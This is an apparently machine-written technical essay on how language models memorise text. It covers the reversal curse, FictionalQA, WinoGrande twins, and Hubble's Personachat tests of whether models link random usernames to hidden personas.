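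Swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always produce a true statement, so tests for the reversal curse need care. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the reversed question must use the inverse of the original relation. If A is the parent of B, for example, the inverse is that B is the child of A. "Dora is a diver" has no useful reversal because there are many divers, and a model that answered every question about divers with "Dora" would be wrong.

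*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) contains a proof that the curse occurs in a simplified model, in which a single weight matrix stores the facts. The argument has three steps:

1. The matrix has one block of weights that leads from A to B and another that leads from B to A.
2. Training on sentences that go from A to B puts positive values in the first block. Under the assumptions of the proof, it leaves the second block at zero.
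3. When the model has to go from B to A, the correct answer therefore gets exactly the same score as every wrong answer.

In this simplified model, learning a fact in one direction has no effect on the other direction. A full language model has many layers and trains on varied text, so the effect is unlikely to be exactly zero. Still, the proof shows that a model could memorise a statement perfectly and be no more likely to give the right answer to the reversed question than a wrong one.

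Hubble's biography tests all start from the person's name, so they do not measure whether a model can recall the name from another fact about the person. The identification numbers would suit such a test well because each one belongs to a single person.

### Other items of the same kind

Training on many texts of one kind can make a new text of that kind more likely, even if the model has learned nothing about its particular content. The template made new YAGO biographies more likely under the perturbed models in this way. Those models may also have learned more of the usual associations between details, such as which universities people from a given country attend.

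Inserting test questions mostly brought no such benefit. Wei and colleagues compared the perturbed and standard models on questions that neither had trained on. The perturbed models did slightly better on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag, no better on MMLU or PIQA, and worse on WinoGrande and a few versions of HellaSwag. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a small number of inserted questions but can't learn the task from so few.

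These two results conflict less than they seem to, because they were scored differently. The biographies were scored by average likelihood, most of which can come from the template, while the test questions were mostly scored by accuracy, which depends on choosing the correct answer. A model that has learned the layout of MMLU questions could assign a higher likelihood to a new question without being any more likely to answer it correctly.

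Training on one set of questions can improve accuracy on another, as training on ARC-Easy did for ARC-Challenge in experiments by Bordt and Pawelczyk. Both are sets of science questions in the same format, so the gain might come from the format, from shared knowledge or from both.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, tried to separate learning particular facts from learning a style. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 events and write a fact sheet about each. GPT-4o then used each fact sheet to write documents in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts, and questions about those documents. The researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the relevant document.

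They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on data that were 5 per cent fictional documents and 95 per cent ordinary web text. In one experiment, they trained on documents about two-thirds of the events and held back everything about the rest. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on questions with four options:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training data (1,984 questions) | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
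| Held-back events (1,052 questions) | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The gain was only half a point smaller for events the model had never read about, a difference well within what chance would produce with this many questions. Training on web text alone brought no improvement, so the fictional documents must have caused both gains. But most of what the model learned from them was apparently not specific to the events.

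Some of the gain came from flaws in the questions. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of them, usually as a nonsensical wrong answer, and the model often ranked it first before training. Among the questions that the model got right only after training, it had initially chosen this phrase in about 26 per cent of those about trained events and 30 per cent of those about held-back events. The model may have learned only that such a phrase is an unlikely answer to a question about a person or a place. The events may also have resembled each other more than the researchers intended.

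An experimenter who tested only the trained events, and not the held-back ones, would have seen accuracy rise by 13 points and might have wrongly concluded that the model had learned hundreds of facts.

The losses on new documents show slightly more evidence of factual learning. Every model reached a lower minimum loss on new documents about events in its training data than on documents about held-back events, but the gap was small.

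FictionalQA also shows that strongly memorising a text doesn't always mean learning its facts. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained on the fact sheets instead of the documents, the loss on the fact sheets fell to nearly zero, so the model had memorised most of them. But accuracy on the questions improved less than in any other version of the experiment, even though a structured list of facts would seem to a person the easiest text to learn from.

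The training data contained only about 66 fact sheets, and because fictional text always made up 5 per cent of each batch, the model trained on each one far more often than on each document. The fact sheets' poor result could therefore come from their list format, their lack of variety or the heavy repetition.

With repeated training on the same fictional documents, the loss on new ones fell at first, then rose as the model memorised the documents it was training on. In trial runs where fictional text made up 50 or 100 per cent of the data, the model memorised its training documents without ever improving on new ones. So a few exposures to a text can make related texts more likely, but many more undo the benefit.

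### Near-twins

Each WinoGrande item has a twin with almost the same wording and the opposite answer. In an invented example, the answer to "The cup did not fit in the box because the ___ was too big" is "cup", and the answer to its twin, which ends in "too small", is "box". Wei and colleagues put at most one item of each pair into the training data, then tested the models on the other.

The perturbed models did worse on the twins of inserted items than on items unrelated to anything inserted. This is probably the clearest case in Hubble where memorising a text made a model worse at something closely related to it. If the model had learned the reasoning behind the inserted sentence, the twin should have become easier.

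For items inserted as multiple-choice questions, this is probably because the model has memorised a nearly identical question followed by the other answer, and the small change at the end does not stop it from repeating what it memorised.

For completed sentences, it is less clear how memorisation does the harm. A model that has memorised "because the cup was too big" gives "cup" a high probability in the gap, which favours the wrong answer to the twin. But after "the cup was too", it also gives "big" a high probability and "small" a low one, which lowers the score of that same wrong answer. The net effect depends on how much each probability has changed and on which words count towards the score.

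The models also failed to transfer answers from one question format to another. When an item was inserted as a multiple-choice question but tested in the fill-in format, accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose, even though the correct answer was the same in both formats.

The effect was the opposite on ELLie, where many items share a first sentence but ask for different missing words. The perturbed models correctly answered more than half of the items that were never inserted, while the standard models answered almost none correctly.

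An invented example shows why memorising one item might help with a related one. Suppose several items share the sentence "Anna sliced the bread with a knife, and Tom did too". One item requires the model to work out what Tom sliced, and another what he used. Training on either item makes the model more likely to produce the words of the shared sentence, which contains both answers.

Answer format may also help explain the ELLie scores. The test counts only exact matches, so a model that understands the sentence but phrases its answer differently gets no credit. The standard models may have scored near zero partly because they did not answer in the expected form, which the inserted items could have taught the perturbed models. Comparing unseen items that share a sentence with an inserted item to those that do not would show how much each explanation contributes.

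### Whether the memorised words support or compete with the answer

The results for WinoGrande and ELLie suggest that memorising a text helps with a related item when the text's words support the new answer and harms it when they compete with that answer. Next-token prediction gives some reason to expect this, because the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others.

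Suppose a model has memorised a text in which a certain phrase leads to the word "cup", and that this has raised the probability of "cup" from 0.2 to 0.9. The probability left for all other words has dropped from 0.8 to 0.1. For a related item with the same phrase, there are three possibilities:

- If the item also continues with "cup", the log-likelihood of that token rises by 1.50.
- If it continues with a different word, and all the other words keep their relative proportions, the log-likelihood falls by 2.08.
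- If the item has quite different words before this point, the calculation does not predict a change in either direction.

The rule fits several results. New YAGO biographies follow the same template as the inserted ones, so memorising the inserted ones makes most of the new biographies' tokens more likely. The multiple-choice twins in WinoGrande have nearly the same words before the answer but need a different answer. Reversed facts and paraphrased MMLU questions share few exact sequences with the training text, and memorisation helps little or not at all with them.

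It may also explain the later rise in loss on new FictionalQA documents. Documents about the same event use many of the same names and phrases but continue in different ways. As the model becomes more certain of the continuations it has memorised, it assigns less probability to others. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not test this explanation, and excessive repetition can also harm a model's predictions in other ways.

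The rule does not fully explain two results. In the WinoGrande items that switched from multiple choice to the fill-in format, the memorised sentence had a blank in place of the answer. Memorising it should make both candidate words less likely there, but it is not obvious why the likelihood of the correct word should fall more. The gain from ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge is also hard to explain by shared wording, since the two sets contain different questions.

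Models trained on one sentence from each of Hubble's paraphrase pairs came to prefer it to the held-back sentence, which has the same meaning and many of the same words. This preference alone does not show whether the held-back sentence became less likely or became more likely by a smaller amount.

To test this directly, researchers could write two new items for each inserted sentence, one that continues the shared words in the same way and one that continues them differently. Comparing the likelihood of each token under a standard and a perturbed model would show where in each item the likelihood rose or fell. Repeating the comparison at each number of copies would show whether insertion helps at low repetition but hurts at high repetition, as it did for new documents in FictionalQA.

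## Memorised chats and the unstated traits of their authors

People's chats can imply traits that nobody writes down, and the wording of the chats is often quite different from a description of those traits. Wei and colleagues found that as models memorised the chats more strongly, they assigned these traits a lower likelihood, although they could sometimes match a list of traits to the right username.

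### The chats and the hidden personas

The chats come from the Personachat dataset, which Zhang, Dinan and colleagues introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018). Each conversation is between two crowdworkers. As Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ConvAI2 persona-chat dataset*, explain, the organisers paired the workers at random and asked each to act the part of a given persona. Wei and colleagues then turned these conversations into a privacy test:

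1. They renamed the first speaker "chatbot" in every conversation and gave the second a random username made from a list of nouns, such as FloodBassoon371.
2. They drew the number of copies of each conversation at random, from 0 to 256.
3. They inserted the conversations into the training data but left out the personas.
4. After training, they tested whether the models connected the second speaker's username with that speaker's persona.

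The usernames are random, so a standard model cannot predict which persona goes with which name. This makes the test cleaner than the nationality test in the biographies, where a model could predict nationality from the person's name. The test excludes the first speaker, whose name is the same in every conversation and so does not identify anyone.

Wei and colleagues chose Personachat because even small models trained on chat histories had leaked personas in their early experiments, which they do not describe. If the chats made up more of the training data than they do in Hubble, stronger leakage would not be surprising.

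Some other evidence suggests that chats of this kind reveal personas. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to engage its partner with personal topics, and found that the resulting dialogue could be used to predict the partner's profile. But a conversation in which one side is trained to draw out personal details may reveal more than a chat between two crowdworkers.

### What one chat reveals

The example that Wei and colleagues print begins with the first speaker mentioning a part in a telenovela. FloodBassoon371 replies that dancing is "my ticket to fame" and, when asked what kind of dancing, says anything but dancing to country music. The persona behind these replies has five traits:

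| Trait in the persona | Evidence in the printed part of the chat |
|---|---|
| Is an amazing dancer | Strong: expects to become famous through dancing |
| Has knee-length blonde hair | None |
| Volunteers at animal shelters | None |
| Cringes at country music | Strong: hates dancing to it |
| Is a terrible speller | None: spells every word correctly |

A reader who remembered this part of the chat perfectly could infer two of the five traits. The rest of the conversation may reveal others, but the crowdworkers did not have to mention every trait in their personas.

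This matters because Wei and colleagues report scores only for the persona as a whole. Suppose the five sentences are equally long and each starts with a log-likelihood of −1.0 per character. If memorising the chat raises the two implied traits to −0.8 but lowers the other three to −1.2, the average falls to −1.04. The persona becomes less likely even though both traits the model could have learned from the chat become more likely. Separate scores for each sentence would show whether this happened.

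### The fall in persona likelihood

Wei and colleagues measured the normalised log-likelihood of each chat and of the persona behind it. The perturbed models memorised the chats, as they did the other inserted texts. But the log-likelihood of the persona "decreases as the strength of memorization of the chat history increases". They equate stronger memorisation with lower dilution, and report that the effect was more prominent in the 1B models than in the 8B models.

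They plot this result but give no numbers for the size of the fall. A fall that looks small on the plot could still be large for the whole persona. FloodBassoon371's persona has about 150 characters. If the plot shows log-likelihood per character, a drop of 0.05 would lower the total log-likelihood by 7.5, making the whole persona about 1,800 times less probable.

The 8B models memorise inserted texts more strongly than the 1B models do, so the fall should have been larger in the 8B models if it depended only on memorisation strength.

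It is also unclear whether Wei and colleagues meant chats that are more strongly memorised because the model trained on more copies of them or because it trained on a shorter corpus. These two cases need different controls. The paper's plot covers both, and "strength of memorization" fits either, but "lower dilution" suggests the shorter corpus.

### More copies in the same model

The first comparison is between personas whose chats had different numbers of copies in the same model's training data. The same model scores every persona, so the length of training can't explain a fall. Because of random assignment, the personas behind chats with 256 copies should be about as predictable, on average, as those behind chats with none.

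A standard model can serve as a check, because it did not train on any of the chats. According to allegrolab's *Hubble 1B Standard (100B tokens)*, the information page for one of the standard models, the models in each pair differ only in the inserted content. The standard model's persona scores should therefore be about the same at every copy level. If they also fell towards 256 copies, the personas in that group would happen to be harder to predict.

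Chance differences between groups are a bigger concern for personas than for chats. Hubble's small groups at 256 copies give precise averages only for texts the models have memorised. The models never trained on the personas, so there is no reason to expect persona scores to vary less at 256 copies. With a tenth as many personas as the one-copy group, the 256-copy group would have an average about three times as uncertain. Subtracting the standard model's score for each persona would remove much of this noise.

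Shared personas could also weaken the comparison. According to *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents* (2018), the original dataset has only about 1,000 different personas. If two chats share a persona, and one chat is inserted 256 times and the other never, the persona's likelihood will count towards both groups. This overlap would make the groups look more alike and hide part of any real effect.

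Training on so many chats may also have changed the likelihood of all personas, much as the shared template did for the biographies. Comparing the two models at zero copies measures this general change, while comparing copy levels within the perturbed model measures what each persona's own chat adds.

### A shorter or longer corpus

The second comparison is between the models trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the number of copies held fixed. The model trained on the smaller corpus memorises the chats more strongly, but it is also weaker and may assign a lower likelihood to any persona.

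General tests of the standard models suggest that this is a real concern. In LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the scores that Wei and colleagues report correspond to these typical probabilities for the correct word:

| Standard model | After 100B tokens | After 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 15% | 18% |
| 8B | 25% | 31% |

None of these models had trained on the chats, yet at both model sizes the one trained on the smaller corpus gave the right word a lower probability. If the same holds for personas, comparing only the perturbed models would overstate the effect of memorisation.

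The remedy is to compare each perturbed model with its own standard model first. Some invented scores per character show how this works:

| Corpus | Standard model | Perturbed model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100B | −0.95 | −1.03 | −0.08 |
| 500B | −0.90 | −0.93 | −0.03 |

The persona is 0.10 less likely under the perturbed model trained on the shorter corpus than under the one trained on the longer corpus. Half of that gap also exists between the standard models, so the chats did not cause that half. The remaining 0.05 comes from stronger memorisation.

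Wei and colleagues plot the standard models alongside the perturbed ones, but in describing the fall they do not say how much of it remains after this subtraction. The evidence is therefore strongest if the fall also appears across copy levels within one model. If it appears only between corpora, some or all of it could be due to differences in how well the models predict English.

The models trained on the shorter corpus were weaker in general, but this probably does not explain why the fall was larger at 1B. On LAMBADA, the longer corpus raised the typical probability by about a quarter at 1B and slightly less at 8B. This is only a rough guide, since LAMBADA passages are not much like personas.

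### With or without the username

A persona's likelihood also depends on the text before it. When Wei and colleagues report the fall, they do not specify whether they scored the persona alone or after the username. The task list in their published code describes the measurement only as "persona perplexity".

If the persona stands alone, the prompt doesn't identify whose it is, so a fall in its likelihood would mean that memorising the chat had made this description less likely in general. If the username comes first, the prompt matches a string that occurs several times in the memorised chat, each time before that speaker's own words, so the fall could be limited to what the model predicts after that username.

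Scoring the same personas both ways would separate these cases. Scoring each persona after a username the model had never seen would also help, because any username followed by a colon suggests that a chat message is coming. A fall that occurred only after the correct username would be a much narrower effect than one that occurred in every context.

### Choosing a persona or a username

Wei and colleagues also ran loss-based choice tests in two directions. Each had 10 candidates, so random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

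In the first test, the model received a username and scored 10 personas. One was correct, and the other nine came from other chats in the dataset. This resembles the situation of an attacker who knows someone's account name and wants to learn about them.

In the second, the model scored one persona after each of 10 usernames. The username that gave the persona the highest likelihood counted as the model's prediction. An attacker with a description of a person and a list of accounts might do this to find out which account belongs to that person.

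They ran each test in a plain form and a prompted form. The plain form puts the persona directly after the username. In the prompted form, "chatbot" first asks the user to "tell me a bit about yourself", which makes a list of traits a more natural reply.

When the models had to choose a persona, their accuracy was close to chance. Elsewhere, Wei and colleagues describe this result slightly more favourably, saying that models can infer a user's persona from memorised chats, but with low accuracy.

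Models did better at choosing a username. The best result was 34 per cent, from the 8B perturbed model trained on 100 billion tokens, in the prompted form and on chats with 64 copies. Results were no better on chats with 256 copies, although models usually memorise texts more strongly when they are repeated that often.

The 34 per cent accuracy is somewhat exaggerated because it is the best of dozens of results, but chance is very unlikely to explain a figure this high. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 texts at one copy and usually had about a fifth as many at 64 copies, which suggests around 200 chats. With that many, random guessing would give 10 per cent with a standard error of about 2 points, so 34 per cent is more than ten standard errors above chance.

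Because the usernames were random, the 8B model could only have learned to connect them to personas by training on the chats. This result is therefore good evidence that it had learned to link at least some usernames to personas it never saw. It was still wrong about two-thirds of the time, so an attacker could not rely on its answer for any one person.

### Why the two directions differ

Both tests use the same kind of score, the log-likelihood of a persona after a username. To a first approximation, this score has two parts:

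log P(persona | username) = baseline of the persona + bonus for the match

The baseline is how likely the persona is after a typical username. It depends on the persona's length and how common its words and traits are. The bonus is how much the correct username adds to the baseline.

Suppose FloodBassoon371's persona has a baseline of −60, a second user's persona has a baseline of −52, and the correct username adds a bonus of 3 in each case. The scores are then:

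| | FloodBassoon371's persona | Second user's persona |
|---|---|---|
| After "FloodBassoon371" | −57 | −52 |
| After the second username | −60 | −49 |

The model chooses the persona with the best score in each row. In both rows this is the second user's persona, because it is much easier to predict. The model is therefore wrong about FloodBassoon371 and right about the second user, which is no better than guessing between two options.

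The model chooses a username for each persona by comparing the scores in that persona's column. Both scores include the same baseline, so it cancels and only the bonus affects the choice. FloodBassoon371's persona scores −57 after the correct username and −60 after the other one, and the second user's persona scores −49 and −52 respectively, so the model chooses correctly for both.

Both tests use the same four scores, so the model's knowledge is the same in both. The model can therefore perform near chance on the first test and much better on the second.

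Real scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the match. Suppose the bonus is still 3 and random differences between usernames are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. The correct username will then score highest out of 10 about 34 per cent of the time, which happens to equal the best result in Hubble. If the baselines of different personas have a standard deviation of 15 and the bonus is the same, the correct persona will score highest only about 13 per cent of the time.

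Dividing by length removes some of the variation between personas, and Wei and colleagues report accuracy with and without this adjustment. But a persona about owning a dog will still tend to score higher than one about knee-length hair, because more people write about dogs.

The cancellation also explains how a persona can become less likely while the model still picks the right username. Suppose memorisation lowers the baseline of FloodBassoon371's persona from −60 to −70 but leaves the bonus at 3. The persona's score after the correct username falls from −57 to −67, but its score after the other usernames is −70, so the model still picks the correct one.

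Choosing a username has a similar weakness, because some usernames may lower the likelihood of every persona that follows them. A username from a heavily memorised chat could do this by making that chat's own words more likely to come next. Suppose this effect lowers a persona's score by 4 points after a username with 256 copies and by nothing after a username the model has never seen. After the matching username, the correct persona would gain 3 points from the match and lose 4, for a score of −61. After the unseen username, it would score −60, so the model would wrongly choose the unseen username even though it had learned the match.

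This might explain why the chats with 256 copies did no better than those with 64, though the smaller number of chats at 256 copies could also be a reason. One could test the first explanation by choosing only wrong usernames with the same number of copies as the correct one, so that all 10 carried a similar penalty.

### Subtracting the baseline

If differences in baseline were the only obstacle to choosing a persona, removing them should make the two tests about equally accurate. Wei and colleagues tried a correction of this kind, called mutual-information scoring:

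corrected score = log P(persona | username) − log P(persona alone)

If each persona's likelihood alone equals its baseline in the first invented example, the corrected scores after "FloodBassoon371" are −57 + 60 = 3 for the correct persona and −52 + 52 = 0 for the other. The model would then choose correctly for both users. The correction would not change the choice of username, because it subtracts the same number from all 10 scores.

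In Hubble, the correction did not raise accuracy on personas to the level reached on usernames. The plot of corrected persona choices has a scale marked only up to 20 per cent for the plain form and 15 per cent for the prompted form, so the best accuracies cannot have been much higher. The fairest comparison is between the two prompted tests, and the best prompted result for usernames was 34 per cent.

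One possible reason is that the persona alone is a poor estimate of the baseline. Text at the start of a document is not in a chat, so the model may find a list of traits less likely there, and the difference may be larger for some personas than for others. In another invented example, following an unrelated username instead of standing alone raises the wrong persona's log-likelihood by 8, but the correct persona's by only 3:

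| | Correct persona | Wrong persona |
|---|---|---|
| After the correct username | −57 | −52 |
| After an unrelated username | −60 | −52 |
| Alone | −63 | −60 |

Subtracting the score for the persona alone gives 6 for the correct persona and 8 for the wrong one, so the model still picks the wrong persona. Subtracting the score after an unrelated username gives 3 and 0 respectively, so the model picks the correct one.

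A better correction would therefore be to subtract each persona's average log-likelihood over many unrelated usernames in the same prompt. Since Wei and colleagues have released the models, chats and test code, anyone could try this without training a new model. If accuracy rose to about the level of the username test, most of the gap would have come from how the persona test was scored. If it stayed near 10 per cent, the simple sum of a baseline and a bonus would leave out something important about how these models respond to a memorised username.

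## Why the traits stay unlikely, and whether the model holds them anyway

One might expect a model that has memorised someone's chats to give that person's traits a higher likelihood. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The model has memorised the chat.
2. The chat implies the trait.
3. A model that has learned a text gives a higher likelihood to what the text implies.

If all three premises were true, the traits should have become more likely in Hubble. Their likelihood fell, so at least one premise must be false for many of the traits.

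The safest premise is that the model memorised the chat. Memorisation was weak for chats with few copies, but the personas became less likely as memorisation grew stronger, so weak memorisation can't explain why the personas are unlikely. Still, memorising a chat only requires predicting each token from the tokens before it. A model can learn that "fame" follows "dancing is my ticket to" without learning anything about the speaker.

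### Whether the chats imply the traits

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) defines implication strictly. A set of facts entails another fact if anyone who accepts the set must also accept the other fact. Few persona traits meet this standard. For example, someone who calls dancing a "ticket to fame" may be an amazing dancer or a mediocre one with high hopes. Hating to dance to country music comes closer to entailing that country music makes the speaker cringe.

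A chat can also be evidence for a trait without entailing it. If a trait has a probability of 5 per cent for a typical person and 50 per cent for someone who talks like FloodBassoon371, an ideal reader of the chat would raise the trait's log-likelihood by 2.3. If the chat supports two of the five traits this strongly, the log-likelihood of the whole persona rises by 4.6.

Traits that never come up in the chat add nothing to this gain, and one of them may reduce it. The printed part of the chat is spelled correctly, which is evidence against the persona being a terrible speller. If this halves the probability of that trait, the persona loses 0.7 and the net gain is 3.9, or about 0.1 per token for a 40-token persona. Even a perfect reader might therefore find the persona only slightly more likely, and a fairly small opposing effect could make it less likely.

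### Whether learning a text makes its implications more likely

The premise about implications is doubtful when a model has seen a text many times in the same words. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model a fact. One repeats the same statement in two formats, and the other uses varied examples, including restatements, questions with answers, and other implications of the fact. The researchers then asked new questions that required the model to apply the fact, combine it with other information, or reason about a counterfactual case.

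Repetition led to much lower accuracy on these questions under strict marking, although the models' answers were often approximately correct. Varied wording helped even when the training examples were only recall questions and paraphrases, with no worked applications of the fact. This agrees with Hubble's results for biographies, where the 8B model trained on paraphrases did better when the prompt contained only a name. Wei and colleagues describe what that model learned as "stronger semantic memory".

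The Hubble models were trained on exact copies of the chats, which are less useful than paraphrases for learning what a text implies. The paraphrase models covered only biographies and MMLU questions, so nobody knows whether 64 rewordings of a chat would have made its author's traits more likely. It is also hard to predict which facts a model will be able to use. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* distinguishes inert facts from active ones, and reports finding no earlier study of which known facts a model can build new facts on.

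These problems could explain why the traits did not become more likely, but not why they became less likely. Wei and colleagues do not establish a cause for the fall. There are at least four candidates, all of them hypotheses:

- Memorised lines take probability away from other text.
- The model learns what a chat turn looks like, and a list of traits does not look like one.
- The inserted texts damage a small model's general ability.
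- The model that memorises most has simply had less training.

### Memorised lines taking probability from other text

A model that has memorised the chat gives a high probability to the lines that followed "FloodBassoon371:" in training. This leaves less probability for the persona's first token after that username.

Suppose that the memorised lines had almost no probability before training and take 90 per cent of it afterwards, and that the other options keep their relative proportions. The first token of the persona then has a tenth of its former probability, which lowers its log-likelihood by 2.3. Once that token is in place, the text no longer matches a memorised line, so the later tokens should lose little or nothing. Spread over 40 tokens, the loss is about 0.06 per token. The table also gives the loss per character for a persona of 150 characters, since the unit in the published plot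 is unclear:

| Probability taken by memorised lines | Loss for the whole persona | Loss per token | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

A much larger fall than this would need another cause, or competition in more than one place. For example, the memorised lines might compete again at the start of each of the persona's five sentences. If they took 90 per cent of the probability each time, the total fall would be 11.5, or 0.29 per token. If a memorised line and the persona both begin with "i", the competition moves to the next token, which makes little difference to the result.

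This explanation works only if the username came before the persona when Wei and colleagues measured the fall, and it is unclear whether it did. If the persona stood alone at the start of a document, the memorised lines would take little probability from it. Inserted texts of all kinds appear in only 1.67 per cent of the sequences in the shorter corpus, so a well-calibrated model would give them at most a per cent or two of the probability at the start of a document. Losing 2 per cent would lower the log-likelihood of the whole persona by only 0.02.

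### How learning one answer changes the likelihood of others

Experiments on fine-tuning give this hypothesis some support. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how learning particular training examples changes a model's predictions on other examples. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that develops this work, breaks down the effect of one small update as follows:

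change in the log-probabilities of another text ≈ −(learning rate) × (normalisation) × (similarity) × (prediction gap)

The prediction gap is the difference between the model's current probabilities and the text it is learning, so it shrinks as the model learns the text. Similarity measures how strongly an update for one text affects another, and depends on the model as well as the wording. Normalisation makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the model learns an answer, similarity therefore raises the probabilities of similar answers, while normalisation lowers those of all the alternatives.

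To observe both effects, Ren fine-tuned models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. For 500 of these prompts, he tracked the likelihood of other possible responses during training:

- Rephrased versions of the preferred answer became more likely at first and less likely later.
- Scrambled, ungrammatical versions became steadily less likely.
- Preferred answers to other training prompts kept becoming more likely, although they did not answer the question.

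According to Ren, the likelihood rises and then falls because the upward pull weakens as the model becomes confident in the trained answer, until the downward push is stronger. Answers to other prompts keep becoming more likely because the model is also learning them as the answers to those prompts.

An invented example shows how a statement can gain support from training and still become less likely. Suppose that a memorised line and a related trait each start with a probability of 1 per cent after a username, and that other text has the remaining 98 per cent. A model turns internal scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Training raises the score of the memorised line, and because the trait is similar, its score rises by half as much:

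| Rise in the memorised line's score | Memorised line | Related trait | All other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 5 | 57% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 8 | 95% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 12 | 99.7% | 0.25% | 0.06% |

By the last row, the trait is only a quarter as likely as it was at the start, but compared with all the other text, it has gone from about a hundredth as likely to four times as likely. The fall in the trait's own likelihood hides the strong connection the model has learned between the username and the trait.

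If something similar happened in Hubble, traits the chat supports should become more likely at low numbers of copies and less likely at high ones, while unrelated traits should become less likely throughout. Scoring each trait separately at each number of copies would test this. Ren's result for mismatched answers also suggests that lines from one person's chat could become more likely after another person's username. A persona could then become less likely even if its own chat was not in the training data.

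The comparison with Hubble is limited because Ren's models learned answers to prompts during fine-tuning, whereas the Hubble models trained on whole chats scattered through a large corpus. Ren's formula also applies to single small updates, and the similarity between a chat and a persona under a Hubble model is unknown.

### Words that spread to other contexts

Training on a text can also change a model's answers in largely unrelated contexts. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this effect priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. ("Dilute" in their title means weakening this effect, not adding other training data.) With the help of a language model, they wrote 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". They ran a separate experiment for each text, adding it to 20 to 40 consecutive training batches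 of eight examples.

One text associates joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" when describing sand, polluted water and human skin. To measure such effects, Sun and colleagues divided the probability of the keyword after training by its probability before training, and averaged this ratio over unrelated prompts on the same theme. They measured memorisation with a similar ratio for the original text.

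The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword had been in the text before training. Priming usually followed if the model had given the keyword a probability below about 0.001, and there was very little above that level. Three exposures, one every 20 batches, were enough for this pattern to appear. Sun and colleagues then rewrote 48 of the texts that had caused the most priming, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword less surprising. In PaLM-2, a Google model, the rewriting reduced priming by a median of 75 per cent, and the model still learned the original text. Sun and colleagues could not explain the mechanism.

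Priming could affect a persona even when no username comes before it. Words that the chat and the persona share, such as "country music", might become more likely, and words that appear only in the chat might take probability away from words in the persona. This loss is probably small, however. If a word's probability rises a thousandfold, from 0.001 per cent to 1 per cent, every other word loses only about 0.01 in log-likelihood. Many words would have to become more likely in this way to cause a large fall.

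In these experiments, stronger memorisation did not always come with stronger priming, the effect on other contexts. During the first five updates, changes in memorisation and priming were correlated in PaLM-2 but not in the Llama and Gemma models. Sun and colleagues also separated the two deliberately by discarding the largest 8 per cent of the changes to PaLM-2's parameters, which reduced priming by a median of 96 per cent and left memorisation largely intact.

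### Learning the form of a chat turn

The Hubble models may also have learned what usually follows a username and a colon. In the printed chat, each speaker writes one to three short sentences before the other takes over. A persona is five statements in a row on unrelated subjects, so a model trained on many such chats may give a high probability to a change of speaker after the first few statements.

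This could lower the likelihood more than competition at the first token does. Suppose the perturbed model gives a change of speaker an 80 per cent probability after the persona's second, third and fourth sentences, and a standard model gives it almost none. At each of these points, the persona's next sentence has about a fifth of the probability it has under the standard model. Together, the three reductions lower the log-probability by 4.8, or 0.12 per token.

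The Hubble models did learn the form of other inserted texts. The biographies share a template, which made even those with no copies in the training data more likely. The personas could have benefited too, since their short, lower-case, first-person sentences resemble the style of the chats. The effect of form could therefore go in either direction, depending on whether the gain from a familiar style outweighs the loss from an unfamiliar sequence of sentences.

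If form is the main cause, the fall should appear after any username, including one the model has never seen, and should affect personas whose chats had no copies. It should also be smaller when experimenters score one trait at a time. Form alone would not explain a fall that grows with the number of copies of a person's own chat.

### Damage to general ability, or less training

The general tests count against another possible explanation, that the inserted texts overwrote part of what the 1B model had learned about ordinary English. Wei and colleagues gave the 1B models five worked examples before asking them to predict the last word of LAMBADA passages. After training on 100 billion tokens, the standard model typically gave the correct word a probability of 10.7 per cent, and the perturbed model 11.2 per cent. The perturbed model was also slightly better after training on the longer corpus.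 The other tests showed small differences in both directions.

None of these tests measures how well a model predicts casual conversation, so they could miss damage that affects only informal self-descriptions. A better check would be to compare the two models on new Personachat conversations and personas from people whose chats were never in the training data. The published table of the test scores also contains only standard models at 8B, so it can't show whether the larger model was damaged less.

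The fall could also have little to do with the chats. If it appears only between the two corpora, the models trained on 100 billion tokens may be worse at predicting any persona, in which case the standard models should show the same difference. This cannot explain a fall across copy levels within one model.

### Why the fall is smaller in the larger model

If competition from memorised lines were the only cause, the fall should have been larger in the 8B models, which memorised more, and not in the 1B models.

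| Hypothesis | Where the fall should appear | Does a larger fall at 1B fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised lines take probability | Mainly after the matching username, more so with more copies | Not on its own |
| The model learns the form of chat turns | After any username, even for chats with no copies | Yes, if the smaller model applies the form too widely |
| Insertion damages general ability | Across many kinds of text | Yes, but general tests show no damage |
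| The model has had less training | In the standard models too | No clear reason to expect it |

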